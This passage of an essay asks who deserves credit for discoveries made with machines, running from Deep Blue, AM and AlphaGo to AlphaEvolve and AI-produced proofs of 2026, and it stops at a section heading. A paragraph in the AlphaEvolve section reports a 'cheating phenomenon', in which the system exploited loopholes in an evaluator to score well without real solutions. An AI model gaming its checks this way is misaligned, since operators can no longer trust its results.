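The engineers therefore have a strong claim to the achievement of building a machine that could beat the champion, and a weak one to having thought of any particular move. A sceptic could reply that the standard by which Deep Blue rated positions came from people, including the grandmasters who advised the team. That is true, and it makes Deep Blue more of a joint effort than the unpredictability of its moves suggests. But a person who says that an exposed king is dangerous hasn't thereby found the sequence of moves that exposes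 this one. (AlphaGo's programmers didn't write its standard for rating positions by hand, which complicates the matter.)

Engineers can have even less direct influence on the result when the program breeds its candidates. For Space Technology 5, a NASA mission that launched three small satellites in 2006, a team at NASA's Ames Research Center used an evolutionary program to design an antenna. Each candidate was a set of instructions for building a shape out of bent wire. The program began with random candidates, simulated how each would send and receive radio signals, kept the better ones, and made new candidates by altering and combining them. After many generations, it had produced an antenna that looks like a bent paperclip.

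The mission's planned orbit then changed, which changed the requirements for the antenna. The team revised the objective and ran the program again to get a new shape. The engineers' contribution is fairly easy to tell apart from the program's here. The engineers knew what an antenna for the new orbit had to do and could specify it precisely enough for a program to test, but they didn't need to know what it would look like. They had also decided that it would be made of bent wire, so the program could not have produced a dish.

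The antenna is a stronger case than most because the engineers could build it and measure it. A simulator can be wrong, and a search may find designs that score well only because of the error, but engineers can test whether a built antenna works. A checkmate can also be verified without a generous interpretation, while the case for Lenat's program AM depended heavily on how people interpreted its results.

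### How AM discovered numbers

AM, which Lenat wrote for his doctoral thesis in 1976, had no game to win or theorem to prove. It held each mathematical concept as a record with entries such as definitions, examples and generalisations. About 240 heuristics suggested ways to fill in the entries or define new concepts, and a ranked list determined which task came next. Lenat admits in a draft chapter, *Evaluating AM* (1978), that such a program is very hard to judge because it "has no 'goal'".

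AM defined about 200 new concepts. Lenat considered about 130 of them acceptable, meaning that a mathematician might have looked into them, and about two dozen of those were significant. The other sixty or seventy concepts were "real losers". One was an operation that checked whether two things were equal and then put the word "True" or "False" into an unrelated set. Lenat thought it would have been better left undiscovered. Another came from applying the operation of composing two operations to itself, and then doing the same to the result.

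Two dozen of AM's 200 ideas were good. That is still about one in eight, a very high rate for a program that makes up mathematics. People at the time were astonished, and then tried to work out how AM had done it.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, complain that AM's techniques are "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". They use the program to illustrate a general problem with AI research, which is that people write large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, so nobody else can build on the work. Lenat agreed with the general point, although he wished they had criticized a different program.

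*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) reconstructs AM's most important step, from sets to numbers. Lenat had given AM a definition of when two lists are equal. AM loosened this definition and got a test for whether two lists have the same size. A heuristic called CANONIZE then looked for a standard way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same size would become equal. The solution was to replace every item with the symbol T. A list of a cat, a dog and a horse becomes T, T, T, as does any other list of three things.

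These lists of Ts work like tally marks, and joining two of them gives a tally for the sum. AM then defined addition, multiplication and much else by applying its existing operations to the tallies. It was Lenat who called the tallies numbers, and Haase argues that the link between them and the idea of "all collections of this size" was in Lenat's head.

The name matters for deciding who gets credit, although it made very little difference to AM's later steps and Haase admits that his point might seem "merely a philosophical complaint". "AM discovered numbers" is a remarkable claim about the program. If we say instead that AM replaced the items in a list with Ts and its author saw that the result could serve as numbers, we are describing joint work.

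AM used the CANONIZE rule only once, for this step, when it was most needed, which is another reason to suspect that the rule was a hint from its programmer. Haase explains that CANONIZE could recognise only a few ways of grouping lists, which the programmer had fixed in advance, and that its results were too bare for it to work on again.

Lenat knew about this danger. According to a footnote in *Evaluating AM*, one of AM's ideas counts as new only if AM's author did not know it beforehand, because otherwise the heuristics he provided "might unconsciously encode a path to that knowledge". Numbers and primes both fail this test, but AM has a better claim to the primes. It reached them with a heuristic that is roughly this: if some but not all examples of one concept are also examples of another, the overlap is worth defining. AM applied this to ways of factoring numbers and to pairs, and arrived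 at the numbers that factor into a pair. Haase considers this a good heuristic, since it can be applied to its own results, and it doesn't look made for finding primes.

Two ideas did pass Lenat's test. One was a use of Goldbach's conjecture, about sums of primes, to approximate angles. The other was what AM called maximally divisible numbers, which have more divisors than any smaller number. The number 12, for example, has six divisors, and no smaller number has more than four. AM defined these numbers and found a regularity in how they factor, and Lenat then worked out a small theory about them. He later learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had proposed the same definition in 1915. This is the best evidence that AM contributed something of its own, because the idea was new to Lenat and he can't have been leading the program toward it, even unconsciously.

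Lenat also says that AM made all its reported discoveries without user guidance. Yet the same chapter says that the best examples were "brought to full fruition only by a human developer". Both claims can be true, because AM could reach the definition by itself, but it took a mathematician to see why it was worth developing.

### Why AM's guesses were so good

Lenat gave his own explanation in his 1983 paper on Eurisko. AM represented its concepts as short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp, and it created new ones by making small changes to the code. Lisp is deeply related to mathematics, so a small change to the code for a useful mathematical concept quite often yields another. Lisp has no such relationship with heuristics, so when he changed the code for heuristics in the same ways, he almost always got rubbish.

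The representation had already done much of the narrowing, as it did for the queens. Random changes to an English sentence almost always produce nonsense, but changing a digit in a phone number often gives you someone else's number. AM worked in a language where many small changes produced something meaningful. Lenat says that John McCarthy, who invented Lisp, built in its ties to the foundations of mathematics, so McCarthy should probably get some of the credit for AM's discoveries, though I don't know of anyone who has given it to him.

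In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown question "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts that such programs discover. This is unusually candid, since Lenat wrote both programs. Part of the meaning lay in the fit between Lisp and mathematics, and part lay in how the person reading the printout interpreted it.

This shows that nobody knew how much each part of AM had contributed, not that AM was a fraud or that its heuristics did nothing. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich complained in 1987 that AM was a success because it behaved in interesting and novel ways, but a methodological failure because no one had done the follow-up studies that could explain why. Such studies wouldn't have been hard to think of. Somebody could have removed CANONIZE to see what AM did without it, replaced AM's heuristics with random choices and counted the good concepts, or shown the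 output, without Lenat's names for things, to a mathematician who had never heard of AM.

The evidence is clearer on whether AM produced new mathematics. Lenat claims in his draft that a couple of AM's ideas were new to mankind, but Colton (2007) leaves AM out of a survey limited to programs that had added to mathematics.

### A painter that never looks at its paintings

It is even easier to read a lot into a program's output when the output is a picture. Harold Cohen, an already successful British painter, began writing a program called AARON in the early 1970s and worked on it for the rest of his life. AARON made drawings, and later paintings, that hung in museums. It made them from rules Cohen had written about how to form lines, shapes and eventually human figures.

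AARON generated pictures but didn't test them. It had no objective for rating a finished picture, and it didn't make fifty and keep the best one. Cohen had to supply all the judgement himself, first by writing rules that would make nearly any picture worth looking at, and then by choosing which pictures to exhibit. AARON was quite like the program that prints a known solution to the queens puzzle, except that random choices let it keep producing different pictures.

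In *Playing By the Rules*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad says that Cohen didn't consider AARON creative, because it mechanically followed the rules that Cohen had written. But Cohen thought that a newer program of his might be creative, since it could modify itself and was "no longer 'rule-based' in the old sense". Harnad asks what difference that makes, when the ability to modify itself also comes from rules. Adding randomness wouldn't help either. We don't call a faulty toaster creative when it burns a pattern into the bread that its builder never foresaw.

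I think Harnad is right about the toaster but a little unfair to Cohen. Cohen denied that AARON was creative because he had written the rules behind its pictures. That reason no longer applies if a program replaces those rules with others that he didn't write and hadn't thought of, even if he wrote the procedure for replacing them. The difference between such a program and the toaster is whether anything checks the changes and keeps the good ones, as NASA's program did for its antennas. If Cohen's newer program changed its rules without such a check, and he still had to choose which pictures to keep, it was closer to the toaster than he hoped.

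Harnad doesn't think people escape the difficulty. If cognitive science ever finds the rules underlying our creative abilities, he says, it will leave no room for creativity, apart from chance. He suggests we talk about giftedness instead, and that a genius may be someone who can play by rules the rest of us can't master. By that standard Deep Blue has a better claim to genius than AARON, because Cohen had mastered AARON's rules well enough to write them, while nobody at IBM could play chess the way Deep Blue did.

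## What changes when the program learns?

Deep Blue's engineers wrote into its code that an exposed king was bad, so anyone can trace that knowledge to the code. In a learning program, much of the equivalent knowledge is in the learned parameters.

Suppose we want to rate positions in checkers (draughts). We suspect that it helps to have more pieces, more available moves and more control of the centre, but we don't know how much each one matters. We can write

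score = a × pieces + b × moves + c × centre

and leave a, b and c open. The program starts with arbitrary values, plays some games, compares its scores with what happened, and changes the values slightly so that its scores would have been closer. After enough games, the three numbers hold some knowledge of checkers that we didn't have when we wrote the formula.

We would still have supplied the formula, called the architecture, and the procedure for changing its numbers, called the learning rule. We would also have chosen the objective and arranged for the data, in this case games, which can come from people or from the program's own play. Large modern systems are neural networks, with billions of these numbers, or parameters, spread over many layers of simple calculations. Nobody can say what most of the individual numbers stand for.

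### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who had programmed it, after only 8 or 10 hours of play.

Samuel gave the program the rules and a list of 38 features of a position that might matter. The program used 16 of them at a time, each with its own weight, and kept the rest in reserve. He didn't specify how much any of these features mattered, or even whether having more of one was good or bad.

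Learning from whole games was hard because a game lasted about 70 moves and gave only one result. Samuel found a way for the program to learn from a single move. The program could score the current position by looking a few moves ahead, much as Deep Blue did later. Looking ahead usually gives a more reliable score than judging the position alone, just as it is easier to tell who is winning near the end of a game. So the program saved its immediate score for each position and compared it, one move later, with the score it got by looking ahead. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, and the features that had counted in the position's favour needed more weight; if it was lower, the features that had counted against the position needed more. A feature that repeatedly came last in these comparisons went back to the reserve list, and another replaced it.

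The program practiced by playing both sides. One player, Alpha, changed its weights after each move, while the other, Beta, kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. After Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case small changes were no longer improving its play.

Samuel described the program's first seven games as extremely poor. After about 20 games, some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and after 28 it was better than an average player, though it still hadn't learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner. In a follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported that a greatly improved version still couldn't outplay checker masters.

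Deep Blue's engineers programmed it to account for danger to the king, but Samuel didn't put good play into his program in that way. He says he consistently resisted the temptation to give it standard openings. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point in the first 28 games, so he didn't set their ranking either. But he did fix one rule, that having more pieces than the opponent was always good. He points out that if he had reversed it, the program could only have learned to get better at losing its pieces. He gives another reason in a footnote. The program learned by making its early scores agree with its later ones, and it could have achieved perfect agreement by counting the squares on the board, because that number never changes.

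Samuel also supplied the list of features that the program could use. The program could learn that a feature mattered more than he had thought, but it couldn't add one to the list. He would have liked it to create its own features, but he knew of no satisfactory way to do that. He had trouble adding some himself, because he couldn't define some of the concepts checkers experts used well enough to program them.

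### How AlphaGo chose move 37

AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, depended much less on features people had chosen. Its knowledge came from several rounds of training. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one.

DeepMind first trained a policy network on positions from human games to predict which move the human had played. The network gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind then trained a copy of it to win instead of to predict human moves. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, and training raised the probability of moves that led to wins. DeepMind used this stronger player's games to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position.

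During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks with a search. It followed promising lines of play and rated the positions they led to, partly with the value network and partly by having a faster, cruder network play the game out to the end. To decide which move to look into next, it added a bonus to each move's estimated value:

value + k × P / (1 + N)

Here P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has looked into it, and k is the same for every move. The bonus makes the search begin with moves a strong human might play, but it shrinks as the search returns to them. Suppose the favourite has a probability of 40% and another move has a probability of 0.01%. After the search has looked into the favourite 3,999 times, its bonus is k × 0.4 / 4,000, or 0.0001k. The unlikely move, if the search has never looked into it, has the same bonus. From then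 on its low probability matters little, and whether the search returns to it depends on its value. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move it had looked into most often.

AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, on 10 March, astonished the commentators. In its account of the match, Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) records that AlphaGo won the game after both players had used up their two hours.

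AlphaGo could choose a move that unlikely for a human because its estimates of the move's probability and value came from different training. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons that the value must have been very high to overcome such a low probability. She concludes that AlphaGo must have learned this value by playing against itself, because the networks trained on human positions would have had little basis for favouring such a move. She infers this from AlphaGo's design, not from a record of what happened, and some of the value may have come from lines that the search explored during the game. But the human games are an unlikely source, since what AlphaGo learned from them counted against the move.

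Bailey also argues that the move wasn't inevitable. Training used random choices at several stages, so a second AlphaGo trained on the same human games might never have explored moves of this kind. The programmers could not have predicted whether their system would find the move.

To be creative, a move has to be good as well as unlikely. A DeepMind speaker remarks on Google Arts & Culture that anyone can play an original move in Go by playing at random. Most moves that no human would play are terrible, and AlphaGo's value estimate distinguished move 37 from those. People can meet the same standard. Lee won the fourth game with a move that, by Google's figures, also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played.

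Samuel could print out his program's most important features with their weights, but DeepMind had no similar printout to explain move 37, so Go players had to work out AlphaGo's ideas from its games. According to Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017), by October 2017 professionals were copying some of its unfamiliar moves in tournaments, including an early invasion of the corner. Nobody fully understood how these moves led to wins, and copying them hadn't yet brought the professionals consistent victories.

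### AlphaZero and the missing human games

A critic could still credit AlphaGo's skill to the players whose games it first learned from. DeepMind tested this by removing the human games, first in Go and then in a more general program, AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero started with random parameters and the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go, then learned by playing itself.

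AlphaZero used one network that gave both the move probabilities, p, and an estimate of the result, v. For each position, the search produced its own, better-informed move probabilities, π, and the game eventually produced a result, z, which was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training changed the parameters to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty for large parameters. The first part is small when the estimate matched the result. The second is small when the network's first guess about the best move agrees with what the search found by looking ahead. A better guess makes the next search better, which gives the network something better to learn from. This is close to Samuel's idea of correcting an immediate judgement with one that comes from looking ahead.

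In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. Once fully trained, it played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing the rest, though it examined only about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of the games that they built into the program, and say they used no other. They arranged the network's inputs and outputs to match the grid of the board. They gave the program the rules, which it also used to score finished games, and the approximate number of legal moves in a position, which determined how much randomness it added. The program declared a draw when a game of chess or shogi went on too long.

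AlphaZero still found all 12 of the most common human chess openings and played them frequently during training. These openings were new to AlphaZero, as primes were to AM, but not to anyone else. AM's critics could suspect that Lenat had unknowingly built in a path to numbers, but it is much harder to suspect DeepMind of building in a path to the openings, because the same algorithm, with almost the same settings, learned chess, shogi and Go. The finished networks were quite different, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network that has learned chess can't play Go well. So DeepMind's learning procedure was general, and the knowledge of chess openings was in the learned parameters. As with Deep Blue, building the system and finding the moves were separate achievements.

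Not every program can do without human examples. AlphaZero could because the rules of chess reliably determine the result of each game, for as many games as it needs to play. Some problems in mathematics have a similar rule for checking answers, but there is no such rule for judging whether a novel is good.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) was one of the first systems to use a language model to get new results on open problems, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). One of these problems was about cap sets, which are sets of points on a grid that wraps around at the edges, with no three points in a line. FunSearch wrote programs that built larger cap sets than any previously known. Among other results, its successor, AlphaEvolve, improved some methods for multiplying matrices.

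Both systems work by repeating a loop. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain it with the problem of connecting 50 points by as many lines as possible without making a triangle or a four-sided loop. The obvious approach is to start with a random network of lines and keep making small changes that improve it. FunSearch changes a program that draws the network instead:

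1. A person writes an evaluator, which counts the lines and subtracts points for forbidden shapes, and a simple program to start from.
2. A language model receives some of the better programs so far and writes new variations on them.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores the network it draws.
4. The best programs stay in the pool, and the loop begins again.

Searching among programs helps because the best networks are often very regular, and a short program can describe a regular network. Most mediocre networks have no short description. Lenat similarly attributed AM's success to the fit between Lisp and mathematics. But AM changed its code blindly, while a language model trained on a great deal of human code has learned which changes are likely to make sense.

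FunSearch usually changed 10 to 20 lines of code and needed millions of attempts, while AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and usually needs only thousands. For most problems, Georgiev and his colleagues had AlphaEvolve write search programs. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, and could try millions of candidates. The language model therefore wrote the heuristics, as Lenat had hoped Eurisko would, and an ordinary program used them to find the solution.

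| Part of the loop | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| The problem | Mathematicians, in many cases decades ago |
| The evaluator, the starting program and any advice | The operator |
| The rules for keeping and varying programs | DeepMind's developers |
| The variations | The language model, which learned from other people's text and code |
| The solution | A search program that the language model wrote |
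| A proof that the solution works in general | The operator or another AI system, when there is one |

### What the operator adds

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. In most cases it rediscovered the best known solution, in several it found a better one, and in some it fell short. The improvements could be small. One problem was to find the smallest set that contains a line in every direction, in a geometry whose coordinates wrap around at a prime number p. In three dimensions, the best known sets had about ¼p³ + ⅞p² points, with an error that could grow in proportion to p. For roughly half of the primes, AlphaEvolve found smaller sets, with exactly ¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛ points.

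Preparing a problem for AlphaEvolve took at most a few hours on average, but the program always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem. Good advice in the prompt almost always improved the result.

Just telling a program that a better solution exists can be a large contribution. For a related problem in two dimensions, Georgiev and his colleagues first gave AlphaEvolve no hints, and it found sets that left out about q log q of the q² points. When they told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, without explaining how, it immediately began finding sets of roughly that kind and eventually matched the known result. For q = 10,201, the second figure is about eleven times the first, ignoring constants. A chess teacher helps in the same way by telling a student that there is a checkmate in three moves. The student still has to find it, but she knows to keep looking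 if she first sees a way to win a pawn.

The help can also go the other way. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve built a solution from surfaces so complicated that another AI system, Deep Think, struggled to analyse it. The mathematicians simplified the approach by hand and found a better solution. Tao, one of the four authors, took up their solution in a paper of his own.

The team also changed one part of the system to see what happened, which nobody did for AM. On a fairly easy problem, a small language model needed about twice as many attempts as a large one but still beat the published record for a few dollars. On the harder two-dimensional problem, the small model couldn't find the most elaborate solutions. Mixing in some calls to a weaker model sometimes gave better results than using only strong ones, perhaps because its suggestions, though worse, were different. So the language model's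 contribution varies from problem to problem, and where a cheap model and a lot of computing are enough, more of the credit probably belongs to the search.

The operator has the most control over the evaluator, and can also do the most damage there. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in an evaluator instead of real solutions. For example, if a problem calls for a function that is positive everywhere but the evaluator only checks certain points, a function that dips below zero between those points can get an excellent score. This is specification gaming, or scoring well on the stated objective in a way its author didn't want. Nobody wants credit for such a result, but it comes about in the same way as a good one. In both cases, the operator hadn't thought of the result, and the loop found it because the score went up.

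### Is it all recombined human work?

Georgiev and his colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at finding solutions that need the "right combination of standard ideas" and were within reach, but that nobody had taken the time to find. They say it probably isn't the right tool for problems that need deep new insights. This raises the common objection that a system containing a language model shouldn't get credit, because such models only recombine what people have already written.

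Language models depend on people more than AlphaZero did. For AlphaZero, the rules of the game determined what counted as success. A language model begins by learning to predict the next word in human text, so its first standard of success is whatever the person wrote next. The writers therefore supply both the examples and the standard, usually without knowing it. Developers now add further training on tasks with checkable answers, which makes the models a little more like AlphaZero.

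The usual reply is that people recombine things too, which is much like Turing's reply to Lovelace. Boden counts unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas as one kind of creativity. Wilbur Wright wrote that he wanted to use everything already known about flight and then add to it if he could.

Both sides tend to conflate repeating an idea that somebody already had, perhaps in different words, with combining ideas that nobody had combined before. If a model repeats an idea, the discovery belongs to whoever had it first, but a new combination doesn't belong to the people whose ideas it combines. Finding a good combination can also be most of the work. A field with 1,000 standard ideas has about 166 million possible combinations of three, nearly all of them useless.

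Mossel (2026) argues in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that nobody can currently tell whether a language model has reasoned its way to a proof or plagiarized it. A proof is evidence of reasoning if the training data contained nothing like it, and of plagiarism otherwise, but the major commercial developers don't publish their data. Even if they did, the idea might appear there in another language or notation. He adds that a model's output often contains no claim of discovery, only a statement that a search found no earlier source, and the user then announces that the result is new.

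One of AlphaEvolve's results illustrates the difficulty. In four dimensions, it constructed a set containing a line in every direction. Over most of the space, the set was the same as a published one apart from trivial changes, and it was fairly similar in the rest. Georgiev and colleagues considered this a great example of AlphaEvolve finding deep structure, especially since they hadn't explicitly given it the paper describing the published set. But that paper may have been in the language model's training data. If so, AlphaEvolve's achievement would be more like reproducing most of a known solution and improving the rest.

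Mossel wants anyone who claims that an AI system made a discovery to release the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model and a full transcript of the prompts and responses. IBM has published the first three for its Granite models, which he calls a notable exception to the usual secrecy. He also suggests comparing how well a model does on knowledge from before and after its training data ends, since a model that only retrieves should do much worse on the newer results. With an open model, researchers could also retrain it without the papers that contain an idea and see whether it can still arrive at the idea, which would be an expensive but direct test.

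Mossel is too pessimistic about results that beat a record. When AlphaEvolve finds a better solution than any known in print and an evaluator confirms the score, the model can't have copied the whole solution from the literature, unless it found an obscure paper that the experts missed. That is less plausible when the system improved its score gradually over thousands of recorded attempts. Mossel also cites researchers who showed that standard search methods could find some of the matrix multiplication algorithms credited to AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system. This weakens the case for calling AlphaTensor's methods superhuman, but it doesn't show that AlphaTensor took the algorithms from anyone. AlphaTensor was based on AlphaZero and didn't learn by reading papers.

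None of this evidence would settle whether people only recombine existing parts or sometimes add new ones, as Samuel hoped his program would add features to its list. Nor would it settle whether a language model can add new parts. One test would be to train a model only on writing from before some date and see whether it produces concepts that people introduced later. If it only found new uses for the old concepts, the objection would be much stronger. The proofs that language models produced in 2026 don't settle this either, because no one outside the companies knows everything those models were trained on.

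### Humanity as the maker

Another response is to credit humanity as a whole with creating what the machine produces. The Legal 500's *Who Is The Creator?* (2026) argues that we should regard every output of generative AI as human-made, whoever wrote the prompt. A person who uses a knitting machine still chooses the pattern, and we call the cardigan human-made. People also supplied the languages, mathematics, training text and model design behind generative AI.

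The article concedes that almost everyone also builds on other people's work, but it argues that people differ from generative AI in how the chain of discovery began. The first farmers had no teachers and learned from the land by trial and error, and Wilbur Wright got an idea for controlling an aircraft by watching a buzzard twist its wing tips. Generative AI, by this account, joined the chain very late and has never discovered anything for itself.

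This is a good answer to the claim that a language model starts from nothing, but its last step doesn't fit every learning program. AlphaZero learned chess openings by trial and error, without a teacher, much as the first farmers learned to grow food. It didn't invent chess or choose its goal, but the farmers didn't invent the land either, and we still credit them with farming. AlphaEvolve is somewhere in between, since its ideas come from human writing but its evaluator can reject them for reasons that no human author supplied.

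The article also cites research on model collapse. Models that train carelessly on the output of earlier models lose the rarer parts of what they had learned, although researchers can prevent this by keeping the original human data in the training set. This shows that language models need human writing, but they may still add something to it, just as a scientist who needs other people's papers can still write valuable ones of her own.

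A bigger problem is that Lichtman's proof also depended on what humanity had made, yet we credit him because he did something the rest of us had not done with the same inheritance. If we credit humanity for a machine's proof, we still don't know whether the program, its programmers or the operator did something like that. We also give little recognition to the people who wrote the training data, because a mathematician whose paper supplied the key step in the proof would get the same credit as someone who has never written any mathematics.

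## Who did what in the AI-produced mathematics of 2026?

Price's proof was an early and fairly friendly case. Later in 2026, AI systems proved much more famous statements, and people quarrelled in public over whose proofs they were. For each result we can ask who posed the problem, who chose the direction, who supplied the earlier ideas, who produced the argument, who checked it and who explained it.

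### A disproof signed by a company

If we draw points on a sheet of paper, we can count the pairs that are exactly one centimetre apart. Four points can give five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that as we add points, the highest possible count grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof, showing that some arrangements have more such pairs than his conjecture allows.

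Erdős posed this problem, as he did the one about primitive sets. OpenAI tests its unreleased models on open research problems, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that one of them produced the disproof during such a test. Other mathematicians soon used the result. OpenAI lists five later papers, including one in which Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov argue that another well-known conjecture, about sums and products, is false for real numbers.

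OpenAI published the disproof under the company's name, whereas the paper on Price's problem has eight human authors. A company name can cover the engineers who trained the model, the staff who gave it the problem, whoever edited the text, and perhaps the model. Readers can infer from the name that OpenAI is answerable for the proof, but not which of these contributors should get the credit.

### Ten results for $2,000

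On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results, from an internal version of the model it began releasing in September as GPT-6 Astra. It wrote that the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems" came to "roughly $2,000 at Sol API rates", meaning the prices customers pay to use its Sol model. Reports have differed on whether this was the cost of one problem or of all ten, but OpenAI's wording suggests all ten. The figure excludes the cost of training Astra.

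People prepared the manuscripts with Astra's help. Astra also translated each argument into Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the results, but said its system had generated the mathematical arguments.

The complaints were about earlier ideas. One of the ten results concerns how tightly equal balls can fill a space with a thousand dimensions or more. Nobody knows the exact answer, but Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies showed in 2003 that any function with certain properties gives an upper limit, so a better function gives a better limit. Astra's proof improved the best known limit. One of its steps applied the Mellin transform, a standard mathematical tool, to these functions.

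OpenAI presented this step as new. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, points out that he and a collaborator had published it in 2016 and that OpenAI didn't cite them. When he searched Google for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform", their paper was the first hit. (An hour later, OpenAI's own posting had overtaken it.)

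Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, also says that OpenAI "surely" used the paper to train its models. He infers this from the similarity between the two passages. He may well be right, but a model trained on material about both the functions and the transform could also have combined them independently. His complaint about the citation is stronger because it doesn't depend on where the idea came from. A mathematician who rediscovers something still has to cite whoever published it first, and this paper was easy to find.

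Miller's share of the credit for the proof is less clear. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the proof hinges on his argument, and quotes him saying OpenAI ignored earlier work "in a deliberate way". His own note is milder. He is "deeply impressed" by the result, and compares OpenAI to an academic who announces a stunning theorem while plagiarizing "less-critical details". He would like to think that the model couldn't find the right citations. He also says the problem is systematic, though he stopped reading soon after the second page.

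Others did find a problem with a second result, which concerns groups, the algebraic objects used to describe symmetry. Some groups are sofic, which roughly means that simpler groups can approximate them in a particular way. Mathematicians had long wondered whether all groups are sofic, and Astra's proof shows that at least one is not. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned. When he and some colleagues examined the proof as they would a human one, they found that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

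The ideas should be credited to those two papers, but Astra's contribution was to put them together. Fournier-Facio accepts that OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to attribute the ideas in the paper. He objects to the announcement, which said that there had been no progress on the main result for the ten problems in at least a decade. He blames "the big PR machine".

OpenAI changed the announcement. It told Scientific American that it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. Miller added to his note on 16 August that he had still received no reply.

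OpenAI had good reason to be careful about such announcements. In October 2025 its vice president for science wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, and later deleted the post. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) recounts that the answers were already on the internet. The August results were much more substantial because nobody had proved these theorems before, but both announcements left out other people's earlier work.

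### A rumour and 10,000 agents

The largest dispute was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

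The institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B are that the fluid's motion always stays smooth if no outside force acts on it. Statements C and D are that the motion can break down, possibly under a smooth outside force. The statements in each pair differ only in the kind of space the fluid fills. A proof of C wouldn't disprove A, because motion that breaks down under an outside force might always stay smooth without one.

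Allowing a force may seem to make the problem easy. If u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure and ν its viscosity, or internal friction, the force is

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − ν∇²u

We can therefore write down any incompressible motion, including one that blows up, and calculate the force that would produce it. But if the terms on the right become infinite, the force normally does too. The hard part is finding a motion whose terms grow without limit but cancel so exactly that the force stays smooth.

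On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had found one, a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff heard a rumour on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. The staff suggested A and B to some groups of agents, and C and D to others.

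The staff also assigned easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a blowup that needed no outside force. The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler solution. The staff switched to a further trained version of the model when one became available, and used Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others.

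A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof of C and D on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

This involved far more steering than Price's single prompt. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, divided up the four statements, decided where to concentrate the agents and circulated the agents' ideas. By the company's account, they didn't supply the mathematics, because the later prompts drew on what the agents had found. The researcher Noam Brown said of the six open prize problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any," according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

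Even OpenAI doesn't know how much the number of agents mattered. Brown estimated that the multi-agent set-up may account for less than 10% of the success, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*. He thought the model's own ability, and its capacity to work for a long time on several approaches, probably mattered more. Nobody has properly compared 10,000 agents with 1,000, because the experiment would cost too much, so his figure is an informed guess, like Lenat's 60/40.

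The rumour may also have helped. AlphaEvolve did much better on one problem after its operators told it that a better solution existed, and the rumour similarly gave OpenAI's staff reason to think that Millennium Prize problems might be within reach. The rumour was false, because the people it was about had solved a related problem that carries no prize.

### The proof that OpenAI had heard about

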